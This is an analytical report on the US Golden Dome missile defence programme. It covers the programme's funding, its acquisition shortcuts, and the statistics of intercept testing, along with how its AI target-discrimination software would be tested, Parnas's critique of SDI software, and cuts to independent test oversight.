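Congress normally funds the Pentagon year by year, so a programme must show progress each year. Golden Dome got most of its money through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills by simple majority, without the threat of a filibuster. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that Republicans used reconciliation to add roughly $150 billion for defence in the 2026 budget cycle. The Pentagon argues that this gives it more flexibility to make large, one-time investments.

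Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) reported in August that the Golden Dome programme had legally committed 90% of its funding. By then the software consortium had held its early demonstrations, but prototype interceptors had not flown in space.

Some of the money has gone into production. In November 2026, the White House asked Congress for another $5 billion, warning that Golden Dome would otherwise "be unable to continue production" begun with the 2025 money, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (2026). The quoted request does not specify what is in production. More interceptors of a proven type would be little cause for concern, but if the equipment is new, the Pentagon is building it before finishing the tests, a practice defence officials call concurrency.

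Concurrency saves time if the design works, but if it doesn't, engineers have to fix the design and every unit already built, which gives managers a reason to call a fault tolerable. Stopping production is also expensive, because suppliers and skilled workers move to other jobs. The White House made this kind of argument in its November request, justifying the $5 billion by the harm of interrupting production rather than by test results. Members of Congress have complained that the Pentagon's budget documents lack basic information about Golden Dome, which makes it hard for them to check such claims.

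### Fewer reviews, and contracts signed in advance

As direct reporting programme manager, Guetlein has special authorities and a short chain of command, whereas an ordinary programme manager answers to several layers of officials. Each layer takes time but also gives someone a chance to ask for evidence before the work continues. The proposed GOLDEN DOME Act of 2025 would go further and waive some of the Pentagon's usual acquisition rules for the programme. Even if the waiver cancelled no tests, it would leave fewer points at which an outsider could hold the programme back until the results were in.

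The rest of the Pentagon is also trying to buy weapons faster. Trump ordered faster and more flexible weapons buying in April 2025, and in November Secretary of Defense Hegseth told the department to turn its acquisition system into a "Warfighting Acquisition System". GAO's auditors support the aim but note that the Pentagon struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same purpose and, in their view, development was still slow.

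The Missile Defense Agency has also done some of its contracting in advance. Its SHIELD contract covers more than 2,400 firms, from which the agency may order up to $151 billion of work in total. That ceiling is more than six times what Congress granted Golden Dome in 2025. Because the firms have already qualified and accepted the general terms, the agency can order work from them much faster than it could through a new open competition. The arrangement gives small companies a chance to compete for this work, but a place on the list only makes a firm eligible to bid and is not evidence that its product works.

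The Space Force is using prototypes and prizes to develop space-based interceptors, and ExecutiveGov reports that the prototypes should begin flight tests in 2027. In a prize competition, a company does much of the work before it is paid, so private money funds development that the government has not yet ordered. The Pentagon encourages such investment, and in August 2026 launched an online hub to connect companies, investors and researchers with the programme office.

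Private capital can benefit taxpayers because investors bear more of the loss if a design fails. It also lets engineers start before Congress has approved any funding. But investors eventually need production orders to recover their money, and a company that has spent heavily on a prototype has a strong reason to present a successful demonstration as proof that the weapon is ready. An early order is very valuable to companies developing space-based interceptors, because the final missile-defence design may not include those weapons.

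The Space Force sometimes skips competition. It gave SpaceX $4.16 billion for satellites that track aircraft and other moving targets in the air, and $2.29 billion for a network that carries data through space, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the service was abandoning "meaningful competition", and its bill would limit such awards. Skipping competition can let work start sooner, but if the only supplier's system does badly in tests, the Pentagon has no rival product, and waiting for one would endanger the deadline.

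### The middle tier and immature technology

The middle tier of acquisition is meant to prototype or field a weapon within about five years, with fewer reviews than a major programme. The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of its most expensive middle-tier programmes. GAO's assessment is the best public evidence on whether the route is actually faster, and the results are mixed at best.

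GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, which broadly means technologies that engineers have not yet shown working in a realistic prototype. Seven of eight current programmes it examined still had immature technologies. Nine programmes that had started with several immature technologies since 2018 made only limited progress in maturing them. Some of the programmes GAO reviewed are ending without producing anything the military can field.

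These figures show that a short schedule does not make an unready technology ready. They cannot establish that the middle tier causes failure, because the Pentagon may choose it for its most ambitious projects. GAO recommends that fast programmes start with mature technologies, or develop immature ones separately so that they do not delay the rest. The Pentagon agreed, but it has also agreed with many of GAO's earlier recommendations on weapons development and not fully carried them out.

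The first stage of Golden Dome fits GAO's advice fairly well. Guetlein is starting with existing weapons, leaving directed energy and other unready technologies for 2035, and is willing to drop space-based interceptors. GAO's warning applies more to the AI-enabled software, whose maturity is harder to judge than a rocket motor's. The software may run without crashing, exchange data with every radar and display a clean picture, yet still be unable to tell a new kind of decoy from a warhead. Managers under time pressure can easily assume that software that runs smoothly can also make that distinction.

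### The case for speed

Supporters of rapid fielding have a serious argument that waiting is risky. If Golden Dome began in January 2025 and took the 12 years that major programmes now average, it would deliver its first capability in 2037. Guetlein and other officials say that Russia and China are fielding new missiles now. GAO, which has no programme to defend, also calls the Pentagon's slowness particularly concerning when adversaries can adopt new technologies quickly.

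Recent wars have strengthened the argument for fielding defences quickly. During the Iranian attacks, American and Israeli crews had to rely on the systems already in the field, and a better system due ten years later would not have helped them. The fighting also used up munitions. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the committee's bill for 2027 includes $32 billion for additional defensive interceptors. But this experience mostly concerns regional missiles with conventional warheads, so it supports rapid production of Patriot and THAAD interceptors more than rapid deployment of a defence against ICBMs.

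Guetlein told senators in April 2026 that upgrading and connecting existing systems was the quickest way to build a credible defence, El Cronista reports. He accepted that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper missiles cannot work in the long run, but said cheaper technology would come later. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon policy official, likewise told the Senate in September that he expected deployment in phases. On this view, defending a few important places in 2028 is worthwhile even if the full system is years away.

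Supporters can also argue that the military learns by fielding systems. GAO itself recommends starting with a "minimum viable product", a first version with a limited set of useful functions, and improving it after users have tried it. Soldiers notice problems that designers miss, such as a confusing display or an alarm that sounds so often that crews begin to ignore it. The Army still has much of this kind to learn about Golden Dome. It has already earmarked an air defence unit for the system, but Colonel Kevin Stonerook, deputy commander of the task force preparing to operate it, told reporters in October 2026 that "there's a lot we still have to figure out".

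Developers learn more from a fielded system the more often it is used. Iron Dome's developers have had thousands of real rockets to learn from. A homeland defence might operate for decades without facing an ICBM. Its crews would learn whether the network stays up and whether they understand it, but they would need tests to find out whether it can tell warheads from decoys. A government can install the system early and keep testing it, provided that commanders treat it as unproven in the meantime and keep the automatic mode off where they lack evidence that it is safe. A political deadline makes this harder, because a president who has promised an operational shield will want to announce one.

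### Where the 2027 money stands

Funding could also slow Golden Dome, because Congress may not pay for it on schedule. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested about $17.5 billion for the programme. It put only about $400 million of this in the regular budget and left the other $17.1 billion to a new reconciliation bill, which was to provide $350 billion for defence in total.

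As early as June 2026, *'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reported that two senior Republican appropriators, Senators Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, doubted that the bill would pass. By August, Guetlein was publicly appealing for help, although a year earlier the Pentagon had forbidden officials to discuss the programme (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reported his warning that the effort would probably end unless it received the additional money.

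A large party-line bill became even less likely after the November elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027. Hegseth had said he would keep pushing for the $350 billion whatever the result. But Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He did not rule out a smaller one to cover costs from Venezuela and Iran. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *White House Seeks Exemptions In Next CR For Munitions Boosts*.

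The Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican majority instead proposed funding Golden Dome mainly through regular appropriations. Its bill, released on 16 November, would provide $9.4 billion, far more than the $400 million the administration had sought that way but only a little over half of the total request. According to *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026), the committee thought that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success. McConnell said that deterring missile threats was a bigger project than "one-time surges of cash". House appropriators had already called the administration's approach "risky and uncoordinated". These Republicans object to how the programme is funded, but many of them still want the shield.

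None of this was law at the beginning of December 2026. Congress had passed none of its 12 annual spending bills, and a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. A stopgap generally holds spending at the previous year's level, and the current one has no new money for Golden Dome. The White House has therefore asked for a $5 billion exception in the next stopgap, which might run until 31 March. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another stopgap as apparently inevitable, but some Democrats want to withhold their votes unless it restricts money for the war with Iran. That dispute also affects the $5 billion for Golden Dome, which would be part of the same bill.

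If a shortage of money slows production, engineers could have more time to test what they already have. But managers who must save money may cut tests before hardware, since a cancelled test leaves no visible gap at a launch site. They also have to persuade a divided Congress that the programme is succeeding, which gives them a reason to hold public demonstrations under conditions that suit the system. If Congress refuses the exception, Golden Dome will have little more than the remainder of the 2025 grant at the start of 2027, the year planned for its interceptor flights and early version.

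## What would adequate testing of such a system require?

Prototype interceptors for Golden Dome are due to begin flight tests in 2027. If officials announce that a flight succeeded, outsiders will need to know what the testers were trying to find out, how many times they had tried, and how closely the conditions resembled an attack.

There are two main kinds of weapons testing. In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers check the system against its specification and look for design faults while they can still correct them. In operational testing, ordinary military users test the system under realistic conditions, which is meant to happen before full-rate production or deployment, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

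A weapon needs both developmental and operational testing. In a developmental test of a new radar, for example, engineers might confirm that it tracks an object of a certain size at the range in the contract. In an operational test, its usual crew would operate it at three in the morning without knowing when a target was coming, perhaps with jamming or a failed power supply. The radar can pass the developmental test but fail the operational one because the specification left out something that matters in war. But if testers skip the developmental work and the crew succeeds, nobody knows why the radar worked or how close it came to failing.

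### Why nobody can rehearse the attack

Testers can run only a few intercept tests, whereas the Army can drive a new tank for thousands of miles before buying it. Each intercept test uses up an interceptor and a target missile, and it ties up radars, ships and a large stretch of ocean.

Testers also cannot stage a mass attack. Launching a hundred ICBMs at once would be very expensive, and Russian or Chinese officers might mistake it for the start of a war. A test with two or three targets is feasible, but software that handles three tracks may fall behind with three hundred. Testers cannot find out how well the sensors work during a nuclear explosion in space without setting one off.

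Enemy decoys pose a different problem, which more money would not solve. Testers can build decoys from intelligence reports and their own imagination, but Russia and China have strong reasons to hide their best designs and to change them, so any test relies on a guess about what the real decoys would be like.

Testers combine a few flight tests with many ground tests of real equipment and a very large number of simulated attacks. This approach is sensible, and nobody has proposed a realistic alternative. But only the flight tests send an actual interceptor against an actual target in space, so it matters how much testers can learn from a handful of them.

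### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a defence has a true success rate p, and each test is an independent trial under the same conditions. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is pⁿ. If it does pass them all, statisticians treat a value of p as implausible when it gives that result a chance of less than 0.05. The lowest plausible success rate, called the 95% lower bound, is therefore 0.05^(1/n).

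| Successes in a row, with no failure | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Two successes in two tests are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that works only 22% of the time would achieve them about one time in twenty. Showing 95% reliability with 95% confidence takes 59 tests without a failure, or 93 tests if one fails. At two intercept tests a year, 59 would take almost thirty years.

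These figures are harsh because they leave out what engineers know from other sources. Engineers who have tested a rocket motor 200 times on the ground need fewer flights to be confident in it. They can formally combine ground and flight evidence, but the result depends on assumptions about how ground tests relate to flights. Those assumptions are weakest for discrimination, where the enemy is trying to make real conditions different from the tested ones.

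The count is also valid only if the system stays the same. If engineers correct a fault after a failed test, the earlier successes came from a slightly different system. It is reasonable to give them some weight after a small repair, but much less after a rewrite of the tracking software.

### Why four interceptors are less than four times as good

A commander can make up for unreliable interceptors by firing several at each warhead. If the commander fires four, each with a 60% chance of hitting, and the shots fail independently, all four miss with probability 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, so the defence stops the warhead about 97% of the time.

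But shots at the same warhead often depend on the same information. If the software has mistaken a balloon for the warhead, all four interceptors may fly perfectly to the balloon. Suppose that a shared flaw like this defeats every shot one time in ten, while the overall hit rate for a single shot is still 60%. When the flaw is absent, each shot must then hit 0.6/0.9, or about 67%, of the time. The chance of stopping the warhead becomes

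0.9 × (1 − (1/3)⁴) ≈ 0.89

About 11% of warheads now get through, more than four times as many as before. Firing more interceptors hardly helps, because even a hundred could not raise the share of warheads stopped above 90%.

Tests of single interceptors cannot reveal the difference, since the hit rate is 60% in both cases. If the flaw appears only with a kind of decoy that the testers never used, they will measure a hit rate of 67% and overestimate the system's performance. Testers would need 29 trials, under conditions as varied as those in war, to have a 95% chance of seeing such a flaw at least once.

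A shared flaw matters even more in a larger attack. Suppose ten warheads arrive and the defence fires four interceptors at each. If the shots succeed or fail independently, the defence stops all ten warheads 77% of the time. If the flaw, when present, affects every shot, the defence stops all ten slightly more often, about 79% of the time. But in one attack in ten, all ten warheads now get through, which would almost never happen with independent shots. An official who quoted only the chance of stopping every warhead would leave out the more important number, the chance of stopping none.

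### What learned software adds

Engineers can show a learned model a million recorded or simulated objects overnight, so testing it appears easier than testing an interceptor. However, 299 correct answers on simulated warheads establish the model's reliability only against simulated ones, and a real attack may look different.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, expressly including missile defence. Developers may train and tune a model on some sets of data, but operational testers must keep another set that the developers never see. Otherwise developers could fit the model to the test, even unintentionally. The withheld set must include situations both like and unlike those in the training data.

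Testers should report results for familiar and unfamiliar objects separately. If a model correctly classifies 95% of familiar objects and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and familiar objects make up nine-tenths of the test, its overall score is about 90%. Against an enemy who uses only new decoys, it would be right about half the time.

Testers also need to choose their measures carefully, because accuracy alone can be misleading. If ten warheads arrive among 90 decoys, a model that labels every object a decoy is 90% accurate but lets every warhead through. The manual therefore also calls for measuring recall, the share of real warheads that the model finds, and precision, the share of the objects it labels warheads that really are warheads. A model with 90% recall and 50% precision would find nine of the ten warheads, waste interceptors on nine decoys, and leave one warhead with nothing fired at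 it. Whether that is good enough depends on how many interceptors there are and what the tenth warhead is aimed at. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, says that technical scores for a module may not match its performance in operation, so testers should keep revising their measures.

An enemy will also try to cause mistakes. The manual requires testers to attack the model themselves, using both evasion and data poisoning. Evasion means altering what the model observes so that it gives a wrong answer, while data poisoning means corrupting the data it learns from.

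Deliberate deception also undermines the statistics in the earlier table. A run of 59 successes supports a claim of 95% reliability only if the test conditions are a fair sample of wartime conditions. If one decoy design in a hundred fools the model, a random sample of designs will probably make the model look excellent, but an enemy who discovers that design will put it on every missile. Testers may therefore learn more from the worst result that a skilled team trying to fool the model could produce than from an average over ordinary conditions.

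Retraining can also make old test results out of date. Training usually involves some randomness, so the same data can produce models that behave differently. Engineers may compress a model to fit a satellite's computer, which can change its answers. Under the manual, testers plan for both and identify which tests to repeat after each round of training. After fielding, they are supposed to watch for "drift", in which real inputs gradually become less like the training data, and to support a way to return to an earlier version.

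A developer can retrain a model in days, but a series of intercept tests takes years, so the version in service will rarely be the one tested in flight. One reasonable compromise is to freeze the software for operational testing, repeat all the ground tests after every later change, and repeat flight tests after large ones. This would slow improvements, which is a real drawback if the enemy is changing its missiles quickly.

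### Checking the simulation

Any missile defence test programme has to rely mostly on simulations, so someone has to check them against reality. Counting hits is a poor way to do this. If a simulation predicts a 95% success rate, two successful flights do little to confirm it, because a system with a true rate of 70% would also succeed twice about half the time.

Each flight test shows whether the interceptor hit its target, and sensors also record thousands of measurements, such as how bright each object was, how it tumbled, and how far the estimated track was from the true one. Engineers can write down the simulation's predictions of these measurements before the launch and compare them with the results afterwards. If the simulation accurately predicts several varied flights, it deserves some trust for similar flights, but much less for a type of decoy that no flight has included.

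The manual requires testers to validate their simulations and combine them with live equipment to explore rare and dangerous conditions safely. It also requires them to test people and software together. Crews should be able to predict what the system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and respond. This may be the most important test when an operator has thirty seconds to approve a shot, and testing the model alone would not cover it.

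### Where the official guidance stops

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because the Pentagon considers its test methods for it the most mature. It does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The omission of reinforcement learning could matter for Golden Dome because the technique is a natural candidate for assigning interceptors to targets. Officials have not disclosed whether they plan to use it.

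Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to judge weapons independently. Even within the manual's scope, DOT&E may approve exceptions for the systems it oversees, so the manual's value depends partly on who runs the office and how many staff it has.

Testers also need access to the developers' work. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) explains that many methods from AI research are inadequate for Pentagon programmes, because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. The manual partly addresses this by having testers help write contracts that give them access to training data, models and training methods. If the Pentagon signs a contract without those terms, it may have to pay for access later or go without it.

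Developmental testing has separate guidance, including the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The Department of Defense (2025) followed it in September with a guidebook on autonomous systems. GAO notes that such test guidance is generally optional, whereas programmes have to follow policy.

### Testing earlier

GAO's December 2025 report deals with that binding policy. It describes testing as an early warning of problems, though programmes often blame testing for their delays. Many programmes begin with optimistic assumptions about how a weapon will perform, and tests show where those assumptions are wrong. If the tests come late, correcting the faults is slow and expensive.

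GAO compared the Pentagon's policies with four practices of successful companies. Those companies involve testers from the start, test in short, repeated cycles, give testers a digital twin (a detailed virtual copy of the product), and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for software purchases and urgent needs include some of these practices, but its policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely omit them. GAO also examined documents from eight weapons programmes and found no evidence that any had used the practices.

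Some of the delay comes from habit. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers had traditionally not shared their findings until someone signed the final report. Engineers could therefore spend weeks building on a fault that a tester had already found.

The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In his acquisition order of November 2025, Hegseth also told the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements, but GAO had already sent its draft for comment and did not assess the effect. Earlier testing and lighter oversight can both shorten a programme, but earlier testing gives engineers more time to correct faults, while lighter oversight may only make people outside the programme less likely to hear about them.

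GAO's advice suits Golden Dome's software well, because developers can release and test a new version every few weeks, but it suits interceptors less well, because each flight destroys the hardware. Combining developmental and operational testing can also reduce the work left for the final operational test, according to GAO, but that test is still necessary.

### Parnas's argument

Some critics have argued that no test programme could be good enough. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) made this case about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to stop Soviet missiles. In June 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist with years of experience in military aircraft software, resigned from a Pentagon panel on computing for the initiative and explained his reasons in eight short essays. He told the New York Times (1985) that he had no objection to weapons development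 in general.

His argument begins with a difference between software and most other engineering products. If the load on a bridge increases slightly, the bridge bends slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and trust the results in between. But a tiny change in input can make a program behave completely differently, and a large program has far too many possible states for anyone to test them all.

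Programmers get around this by trial and error. They write a program, test it, fix the mistakes, release it, and fix the mistakes that users find. Parnas pointed out that software for military aircraft still shows new faults in battle, even after ground and flight tests that come close to battle conditions. During the Vietnam War, people debugged computers in the trucks that carried them.

The users of a missile shield could not test it realistically before a war, and the war would end before anyone could correct a mistake. Its programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of an attack. They also could not know which sensors and communication links would survive the opening attack. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to be confident in the system, however much money the government spent.

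He expected little help from AI. In 1985 the term often meant programs that followed rules copied from human experts, and he asked whether any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. This objection doesn't apply to machine learning, because a model can learn from data without an expert to imitate. But the model needs representative data on the enemy's decoys, which the defender lacks for the same reasons as before.

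### The replies to Parnas

The Eastport Study Group, the panel Parnas had left, gave the most detailed answer. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) judged that the software could be built with technology that could be developed within several years. The panel conceded that nobody could hold a full-scale test short of war, but argued that the same is true of America's own nuclear missiles, which military planners still trust.

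Planners trust missiles, the panel argued, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, they can expect roughly the same proportion in war, although with so few tests the 95% lower bound is about 60%. The panel therefore recommended a defence made of loosely coordinated groups, each able to fight largely on its own, so that tests of a few groups would be informative about the whole. In certain cases, it found, tight coordination improved performance by only about 20%, which it considered too little to justify the added difficulty of making the system reliable and testing it. It also wanted operators to run simulated attacks through the deployed system regularly.

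This is a good reply, but it depends on a design that Golden Dome may not have. The Army expects Golden Dome to connect "any sensor" to the "best shooter", which requires much tighter coordination than the panel wanted. The panel also warned against designing the weapons first and adding the software afterwards. Golden Dome's first stage has to follow roughly that order, because most of its weapons already exist. If each battery can still fight with its own radar when the network fails, testers can learn a good deal by testing batteries separately, but much less about what the network adds.

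The calculation about four interceptors also shows a weakness in the panel's argument. Loose coordination prevents a fault from spreading, but groups that do not communicate can still fail together if they all run the same software and it misjudges the same decoy.

Some of the disagreement was about how good the defence had to be. Parnas started from Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less sure of success. Cohen and Seitz (1986), in *Star Wars Software*, defended the panel's report, complaining that Parnas was answering his own concerns rather than the report. A defence that works half the time might well complicate an enemy's plans, but it would be a poor reason to tell a city's residents that they are safe.

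Others hoped that mathematical proof could replace testing. A 1985 draft, *Computing for SDI*, argued that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. Parnas answered that a proof can show only that a program meets its specification. In missile defence the specification would have to describe the enemy's weapons, and it might be wrong. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found a significant probability that software problems would cause a catastrophic failure, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which rejected the finding.

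Parnas's argument is strongest against the mission he had in mind, defence against a large and sophisticated attack. Faster computers have made simulation far better since 1985, but testers still lack the necessary facts about the enemy. For smaller missions his conclusion is too sweeping. Regional defences have now faced real missiles in several wars, and their developers have been able to correct faults between attacks. Defence against a few North Korean ICBMs falls in between, because testers can imitate an attack of that size but still have to guess what decoys it would include.

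### Can many small tests replace a long campaign?

Supporters of rapid fielding hope that frequent, cheap tests with industry can replace much of a traditional test campaign. Mineiro, a former Republican staff director of the House subcommittee that oversees missile defence, proposes ways to do this in *For Golden Dome to work*. She suggests that military satellites practise by tracking commercial vehicles, which already re-enter the atmosphere at hypersonic speed. She would also encourage companies to build test facilities and involve them in planning the tests from the beginning.

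Small tests of this kind would let satellites collect tracking data from many more flights than the government could pay for itself. Engineers could repeat the tests after each software update and find faults in the connections between systems early. DefenseScoop reported that Golden Dome's first large tests concentrated on its software and on the links between sensors and weapons.

Mineiro insists on rigorous end-to-end testing as well as small tests, so that the whole chain operates from detection to intercept. She gives the example of a Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of ground software worked in imperial units and another in metric. The mistake cost $327 million, and testing each program separately could have missed it.

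Suppose an intercept has six steps, and each works 95% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the whole chain works only 74% of the time, before counting faults in the connections between steps. Testers would need 59 successes without a failure for each step to show that it reaches 95%.

A commercial re-entry vehicle is also an easy target, because it arrives on a published schedule, releases no decoys, and does nothing to avoid being seen. Successfully tracking a thousand such vehicles would be good evidence that the satellites work, but not that they can follow a Chinese glide vehicle during an attack.

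Industry's role in test planning also needs limits. Companies know their equipment best and can point out where it is likely to fail. But a company that helps choose the final test conditions can prepare for them, which defeats the purpose of withholding test data. It would be sensible to let companies supply targets, ranges and suggestions, while government testers choose the decoys and timing in secret.

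Small tests cannot replace a long test campaign, but they can make it shorter and better. If engineers have already removed simple faults, such as two computers using different units, testers can use an expensive flight to try the system against an unfamiliar decoy or with a damaged network.

### How to judge a test programme

Some details of missile defence tests have to stay secret. Officials could still answer most of these questions in public, or at least in a closed session of Congress, without giving an attacker much help:

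- What claim was the test meant to support, and what result would have counted as failure? Testers should have written both down beforehand.
- How many attempts have there been with this version of the system, including failures and cancelled launches?
- Did an ordinary crew operate it, and did they know when the attack would come, from which direction, and with how many missiles?
- Who designed the decoys, and had the developers seen them or any data about them?
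- How did the learned software do on unfamiliar objects alone, and what was the worst result that a team trying to deceive it achieved?
- Did testers fire several interceptors at several targets at once, and did they look for faults that would make every shot miss?
- What happened when they removed a satellite, a radar or part of the network?
- Did the simulation predict the detailed measurements from each flight before the flight took place?
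- What has changed in the software since then, and which tests did they repeat?
- Could the people who judged the results report a failure without the programme manager's permission?

A programme can fall short on several of these requirements and still justify a narrow claim. For example, if the system succeeded in all ten of a varied set of intercept tests, and a simulation had predicted the results well, that might justify relying on it against a few simple missiles, with a person approving each shot. It would not justify switching on an automatic mode against a large attack with unknown decoys.

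## What testing has been done, and who checks it?

MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational* reports that General Guetlein described two Golden Dome command and control tests at an air force conference on 14 September 2026. He said that both tests, one in December 2025 and the other in the summer of 2026, were successful. He also said that the programme had "the testing evidence that says we're on the right path" and that he expected to deliver an operational capability in the summer of 2028.

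### Two tests of the network

According to DefenseScoop, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said in August that the tests were meant to validate software and "sensor-to-shooter linkages", the paths by which a sensor's data reaches the weapon that fires. He also said that the distances involved were the largest yet. This sounds like developmental testing, which is appropriate for software less than a year old.

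The summer test was in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and Hegseth said the system autonomously defeated drones and cruise missiles with directed energy, which includes lasers and high-powered microwaves. His claim seems to conflict with Guetlein's plan, which leaves directed energy for the 2035 stage. The two may be compatible, since a laser that can burn through a nearby drone may be useless against a warhead in space.

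"Autonomously" is also ambiguous. For decades, Patriot's automatic mode has engaged targets by following written rules, so Hegseth's description does not show whether learned software chose the targets or whether a person could have intervened.

Officials have not announced an intercept of a long-range ballistic missile in either test. Shooting down drones and cruise missiles is not evidence that the system can tell warheads from decoys in space. It is still relevant to the first stage of Golden Dome, because an enemy might well attack the country's leaders with cruise missiles launched from nearby.

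The public also does not know how many targets there were, how many attempts failed, or what would have counted as a failure. Two successes are weak evidence of reliability, and the software presumably changed between December and June. Gibson said his office wants "to learn where failure is so we can build to success". That is a good aim for a developmental test, but testing a system to its limits should produce some failures, and officials have described only successes.

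Gibson was pleased that companies had watched, including some whose products are not yet part of any official programme. Their engineers may have noticed mismatches between systems that Pentagon engineers would have missed. But these companies hope to sell equipment for Golden Dome, so they are not independent judges of it. Gibson did not mention anyone from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, in the remarks DefenseScoop reported.

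He promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the following year, but only if the programme received money for fiscal 2027. Congress had not provided it by early December. The space-based interceptors are further behind. La Nación reports that the Space Force plans to demonstrate an initial version connected to Golden Dome in 2028, the year Guetlein intends to declare the first stage operational. If that stage includes any of these interceptors, ordinary crews will have hardly any time to test them first.

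### What the older weapons have shown

The first stage will consist mostly of existing weapons, which have a longer test record. DOT&E summarises that record in its annual reports. In fiscal 2025, which ended that September, DOT&E credited the Missile Defense Agency's network with several new abilities:

- The Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska tracked a group of objects representing a ballistic missile attack and passed the data to the C2BMC command software.
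- A new version of the Aegis system on Guam intercepted a medium-range ballistic missile.
- Another version of Aegis tracked a manoeuvring hypersonic missile and carried out a simulated engagement against it.

The Guam test is the strongest evidence of the three because a real interceptor hit a real target. But the target was a medium-range missile, which is slower than an ICBM, and one success cannot establish a hit rate. The hypersonic test shows that the ship could track the target and calculate a shot, but not that its interceptor would have hit.

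In its report for fiscal 2024, DOT&E listed the five largest problems in testing and assessing the network and said they were the same as the year before. Testers needed more realistic imitations of enemy missiles, simulations they had checked and whose limits they understood, and better test ranges. The office was also concerned about cyber attack and whether the separate systems could exchange data and coordinate their shots.

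Golden Dome's two tests dealt mainly with the last problem. Connecting more systems could make cyber attacks harder to defend against, because an intruder who gets into one may be able to reach the others. Better targets, simulations and ranges take years to build, so a programme with a 2028 deadline has little reason to fund a range that opens in 2030.

The full assessment is classified. Members of Congress can read it in secure rooms, but outsiders have only short summaries, which the Pentagon removed from its public website in July 2026.

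### What the testing office does

The military services and the Missile Defense Agency carry out most tests. DOT&E approves their plans for operational tests, observes some of the tests and reports on the results. Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's job is to make sure testers design and carry out a test correctly and draw conclusions that the data support (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*).

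By law, the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must oversee the testing of any programme expected to cost more than $525 million in research and development, in 2020 dollars, or more than $3 billion in procurement, according to Defense News. Golden Dome, at $185 billion, is far above both thresholds. If a programme is not on DOT&E's "oversight list", the military service running it may still test it, but DOT&E does not judge the results.

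One example is a Navy anti-ship missile called the Over-the-Horizon Weapon System. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office stopped overseeing the missile's operational tests in July 2025 and will therefore not assess its effectiveness. The Navy still plans to finish those tests in fiscal 2027, but it will evaluate the missile itself.

DOT&E cannot stop a programme, even one that fails every test. Its influence comes from its reports, which Congress and the press read. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, called the office "the hammer" because the services know it will tell Congress if they test badly. He doubted that the Air Force's own test centre always has enough influence to get a fault corrected.

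### From the April memo to the May cuts

At the end of April 2025, the office sent senior Pentagon officials a memo about overseeing Golden Dome. Bertrand reports for CNN (*Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*) that the memo put Golden Dome on the oversight list. Defense News describes it as notice that Raymond O'Toole, the acting director, planned to add the programme. It is still unclear whether Golden Dome is on the list.

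Adding a programme is usually routine, but Defense News's sources said this decision drew unusual scrutiny. Some officials feared that oversight would make Golden Dome slower and more expensive, and took their concerns to the White House. One source said the office was told the programme "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump".

Days after the memo, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, asked the office for a meeting. Musk's company SpaceX was then competing for Golden Dome work. According to Bertrand's sources, the DOGE representatives seemed surprised that the law required so much of the office's work, but gave no sign that they planned to cut it.

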